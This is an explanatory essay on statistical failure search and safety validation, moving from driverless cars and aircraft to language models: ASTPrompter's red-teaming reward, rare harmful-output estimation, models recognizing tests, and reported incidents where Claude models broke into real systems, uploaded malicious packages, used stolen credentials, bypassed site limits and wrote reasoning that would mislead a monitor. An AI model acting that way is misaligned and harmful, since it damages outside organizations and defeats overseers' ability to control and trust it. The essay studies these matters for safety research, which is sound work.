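A harder problem is that the bound holds only for the distribution tested. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models eventually produced an engineering model that met the required standard in all 604 test cases. This puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but the paper claims this only for inputs like those in its benchmark. With cars, p(X) itself may be a guess. In the scene-splitting experiment, Corso and colleagues chose the disturbance probabilities by hand because they had no driving data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification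 and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) offers a partial remedy by deriving a safety probability from a statistical model of a camera-based system, then using new runs to check whether the system in its actual surroundings still fits the model.

The 3/n bound doesn't apply to an adaptive search, because it chooses each run based on earlier ones instead of drawing from p(X). If a search in the pedestrian example settles on disturbing only steps 1 and 3, it will never cause a crash. After 3,000 runs, the formula would put the failure probability below 0.1%, but the true probability is 2.8%.

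In the diffusion experiments, the trained cross-entropy method produced no failures in 1,000 test runs of the lunar lander, although the lander does fail. Plain random testing would probably have found none in 100,000 runs either, but that result would have supported the true conclusion that fewer than 3 landings in 100,000 fail. In tests of an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, adaptive stress testing had an average failure rate of 41% over five attempts, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. A spread that wide suggests that the trained method crashed the aircraft almost every time in some attempts and almost never in others. A tester who made only one attempt could therefore have found many failures or almost none.

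Corso's remark is still reasonable as a rough guide. If a search has regularly found failures in similar systems and finds none in this one, that is probably better evidence than the same number of random runs. But nobody can turn that evidence into a probability without knowing how often the search misses failures that exist. Corso and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper on perception that adaptive stress testing can't guarantee safety when it finds no failures.

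Coverage measures show where a search has been. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the space of trajectories that contains no tested point. Star discrepancy measures whether each region has received tests in proportion to its volume. Either would reveal the gap in the search that never disturbed step 2. But both measure volume rather than risk, so a small gap can still contain a dangerous failure. Long runs also have far too many possible trajectories to cover. For these, the survey suggests measuring coverage of the environment's states and stopping when further runs add almost no coverage.

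A convergence guarantee would provide more, for example a 95% chance of finding a failure within a given number of runs if the failure probability is above some level. A guarantee that holds only after infinitely many runs is no use in practice. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides one for a finite number of runs, which limits the error of an estimated failure probability with a stated confidence. This is close to what was requested in the Stanford AI Lab post, but it covers only importance sampling, not the other three families.

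### Nine tools, and testing the parts separately

The software available around 2021 was less advanced than the theory. All nine tools compared in the survey did falsification, and seven did nothing else. The AST Toolbox, from Corso's laboratory, could also look for the most likely failure, and TrustworthySearch API, a commercial product for testing driverless cars, could also estimate failure probabilities. Stanford HAI described all nine as available, but according to the survey, two were not available to the public.

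Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues later released an open-source program that does all three tasks, described in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023). The program fits a statistical approximation to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test, which may be where the approximation is most uncertain, along the estimated boundary between safe and failing inputs, or among likely failures. The group was using it to help certify machine learning components in an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their main example was a runway detector with two inputs, the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of tests, so the method suits a component like this better than a whole car in traffic.

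That fits the compositional validation Corso hoped for in 2022, when he judged whole-system algorithms insufficient for formal approval. He told Stanford HAI that he expected this approach to need a lot more work. The survey describes one version, by Dreossi and colleagues (2019). The tester runs the simulator with a perfect perception system and again with one that performs as badly as possible. Perception decides the outcome in situations where the car is safe with the perfect system but crashes with the bad one, so the tester only has to look for misread images in those situations.

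Splitting the problem could also save many runs. Suppose a car crashes only if its perception fails and its driving program then fails to recover. Showing that each of these has a probability below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, or 6,000 in total. Showing directly that the whole car crashes in fewer than one in a million runs takes about three million, though it gives 95% confidence rather than about 90%. But the tester has to measure recovery in the situations where perception fails, because fog that hides a pedestrian may come with a wet road, which makes recovery harder too.

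ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, includes a method of this kind. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) finds that it can greatly reduce testing, but warns against reusing data from older vehicles. There is no established way to adjust an old probability if it depends on which system is driving. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) combines the failure rates of perception and driving software with hazards on the road to estimate how often a car will have an accident. Engineers can change one rate at a time to see which component most needs improvement. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) similarly picks out the most critical situations from a grid of possible ones, and leaves tests in large real-world settings to future work.

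## Applying failure search to language models

Corso and his colleagues developed their search methods for cars and aircraft. In 2024, Corso co-wrote a study of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the study used a different kind of test.

### A wargame with people and language models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models handle a military crisis. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, each advising the US president in a fictional standoff between an American carrier strike group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, a team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team planned what to do next. The two moves offered 21 actions, such as holding fire,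 firing at Chinese vessels or calling up reserves.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game. In each game, one model wrote the discussion for a whole six-person team and chose the team's actions. The group ran 80 games per configuration, with ten teams in each of eight versions of the scenario. All three models are now several generations old, so these 2024 results may not hold for current models.

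| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by humans | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

"About as often" means the group found no statistically significant difference. With only 48 human teams, the group could have missed some real differences, so the counts may overstate how closely the models matched the humans. The counts also weight all actions equally. GPT-3.5 matched the humans on the most actions, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels.

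Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's three priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the humans. Even describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference for any model.

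Lamparth and colleagues wrote that it was "currently impossible" to guarantee the safety or behavior of state-of-the-art language models. Formal verification did not scale to them, and fine-tuning on military data would shift a model's preferences without guaranteeing how it would behave. That still seems right in 2026, when verification tools struggle with transformers far smaller than GPT-3.5.

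In this study, the group measured how the models' choices differed from those of human experts, who can also be wrong. It wasn't an automated failure search, because the group varied the instructions by hand and no program looked for the briefing most likely to start a war. They also designed the game to have no best action, so no action counted as a failure.

### What the search needs

Applying the survey's framework to a language model means deciding what each part of it stands for.

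| Part | Driverless car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance trajectory, X | Sensor errors, movements of other road users | Messages from users, web pages and other text the model reads |
| Disturbance model, p(X) | How likely those errors and movements are on real roads | How likely that text is in real use |
| Failure | A collision, defined by a formula | Harmful text or a forbidden action |
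| Simulator | Imitation roads, sensors and traffic | For a chatbot, the model itself and perhaps an imitation user; for an agent, also imitation websites and computers |

(An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser.)

Chatbots are in one way easier to test than cars. The tester can run the actual model on actual text, so a test with a single message needs no simulated environment. The hard part is defining p(X), because the tester still has to decide which messages to send and how likely each one is.

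Randomness needs a different treatment too. Corso and colleagues assume that running the simulator twice with the same X gives the same result. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of weighted options, so the same question can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Testers can count these random picks as part of X, or remove them by always taking the most probable token. They can also hold a message c fixed and measure Q(c), the probability that the answer to it is harmful. For single messages, the failure probability is then:

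P(fail) = Σ p(c) Q(c), over all messages c

Suppose that one message in 10,000 gets a harmful answer 20% of the time, and that every other message gets one only once in a million times. The rare message then accounts for about 95% of harmful answers. An estimate of the failure probability from a test set without that message would be about 20 times too low.

Defining failure is harder for language models than for aircraft because no formula identifies harmful text, so testers usually have another model judge the output. Some agent failures are easier to define. For example, "The agent never contacts a computer outside the test network" is a safety property in the survey's sense, and a program can check it against a log.

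### ASTPrompter

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied adaptive stress testing to red-teaming, which means attacking a model deliberately to find its weaknesses. The work comes from Stanford and Kochenderfer is a co-author, but Corso is not. An adversary, itself a language model, adds text a to a conversation s, and the system under test continues with text s′. The adversary's reward is:

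α U(s′) + ζ U(a, s′) + γ log p(a | s) / (length of a)

U is a score between 0 and 1 from Llama Guard 3, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe. The first term scores the system's own output. The second scores both texts together, because texts that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. The third is higher when a is text the system under test would be likely to write. The weights α, ζ and γ set how much each term counts.

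The main experiment used Llama-3.1 8B and started from harmless Reddit conversations. With ASTPrompter as the adversary, 39.0% of the model's outputs were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best of four baselines and 2.6% with an untrained copy of Llama as the adversary. Raising γ made the adversary's text more natural but less effective. Hardy and colleagues also used the attacks as negative examples in training GPT-2, which roughly halved the unsafeness scores of its replies.

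The third term resembles the reward in the original method, which adds up log-probabilities over a run. But it averages them over tokens, so a long passage can score as well as a short one even though it is far less probable as a whole. On the group's log scale of how surprising each token is, the adversary's text averaged 3.67 and ordinary text from the untrained copy averaged 3.07. Over 20 tokens, that difference adds up to 12, which makes the adversary's passage roughly 160,000 times less probable. ASTPrompter is therefore better described as a search for natural-sounding failures than as most-likely failure analysis in the strict sense.

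The reward uses the probability that the model would write the text, while p(X) should be the probability that a user would send it. The model's probability suits the group's purpose, which was partly to find useful examples for training models early on, but it is only a rough guide to what people ask a chatbot.

The study was also limited to models with between one and eight billion parameters that had not gone through the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions. Llama Guard was used both to train the adversary and to score the results, so some of the successes may be texts that exploit its mistakes. It also scores a text without information about who will read it or why. The group notes that the method would work with any other numerical measure of harm.

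### Estimating how often rare outputs occur

ASTPrompter finds failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen in use. Wu and Hilton studied that problem for small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fixed a distribution of inputs, always took the model's most probable token, and estimated how often that token would be a particular rare one. Importance sampling, here a search for inputs that trigger the rare output, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, and both did better than plain random sampling.

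In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) later showed where these estimates fail, using outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu adapted multilevel splitting to work on the model's internal activations instead of its text. Their method was more accurate in models with one and four layers and about as accurate in a model with two. Extrapolation can still be the better choice when underestimating a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

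*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of harmful chatbot answers than work on single tokens from a four-layer model. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each to five models trained to refuse such requests. None of the requests used special tricks to get past a model's safeguards.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model takes the most probable tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
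|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which was again a language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. Olmo's result suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. It is still unclear how much of the other figures comes from real harm.

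To avoid sampling 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations. They then used the unsafe model as the sampling distribution q for importance sampling. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from plain sampling. But the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers, so it didn't test the method on the rarest cases. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model.

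The group had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, and the rewording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to another, so a tester again needs p(X), here a distribution over wordings. Given such a distribution, estimates for 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly well.

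Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made similar predictions over larger jumps in scale. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce an undesired output. They converted p into a score, −log(−log p), because the highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

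An invented example shows what such a line means. Suppose −log p for the worst query halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Chance that it produces the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see nothing wrong, although a far riskier query would likely come up once the model was in use.

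Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to make a forecast for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecast was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than judging whole answers but only approximates real harm.

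The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, an assumption Corso's course called "the big iid lie". Jones and colleagues acknowledge that data from a small trial release only partly fixes this, since use changes over time. People who want to misuse a model make the problem worse because, unlike pedestrians near a self-driving car, they deliberately look for inputs that cause failures. If one of them finds a wording that works and posts it online, a query that was one in a billion may become common within a week.

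### Models that recognize tests

A search in simulation is informative only if the system behaves there as it would in use. A language model might recognize a test and behave more carefully, which nobody expects of driving software on a simulated road. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, write that the most advanced models can often recognize an evaluation, and they built a benchmark to measure how often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from real-use prompts. At the best layer, it scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

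The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. The comparison groups runs by what Claude wrote, so some other difference between the runs could explain part of the gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary finding by Knecht and colleagues (2026), who studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They found that mentioning a test in this reasoning had little effect on behavior.

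The uncertainty alone is a problem for testers. An outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The uncertainty also makes a failure search that finds nothing harder to interpret, since the model may be safe or may have recognized the search. Looking for likely inputs might help, because text that resembles ordinary use should be harder to recognize as a test. ASTPrompter's reward favors such inputs, although Hardy and colleagues did not design it for this purpose.

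A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

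Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its explanations would also have misled a monitor model that reads the reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. A judge that relies on the system's own account can therefore miss a serious failure.

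### Tests that affect the real world

One reason to test in simulation is that a simulated crash hurts nobody, but for an agent this holds only if the test environment is sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes further cases of unintended actions, some involving US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to avoid limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless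 cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Such cases can also occur without a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

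A failure search with a live connection would be riskier than either of these exercises, because it steers the system toward failure on purpose and may need thousands of runs. Researchers could seal the environment and build imitation websites inside it, but these, like any simulator, would contain only what somebody thought to include. When Anthropic investigated the four break-ins, it found that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It also found that its pre-release tests had given no warning of behavior this severe. Anthropic describes building tests that represent a model's behavior in real use as an open research problem.

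Models may also recognize a sealed imitation more easily as fake. Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about using the 30% figure to predict how they would act on real systems.
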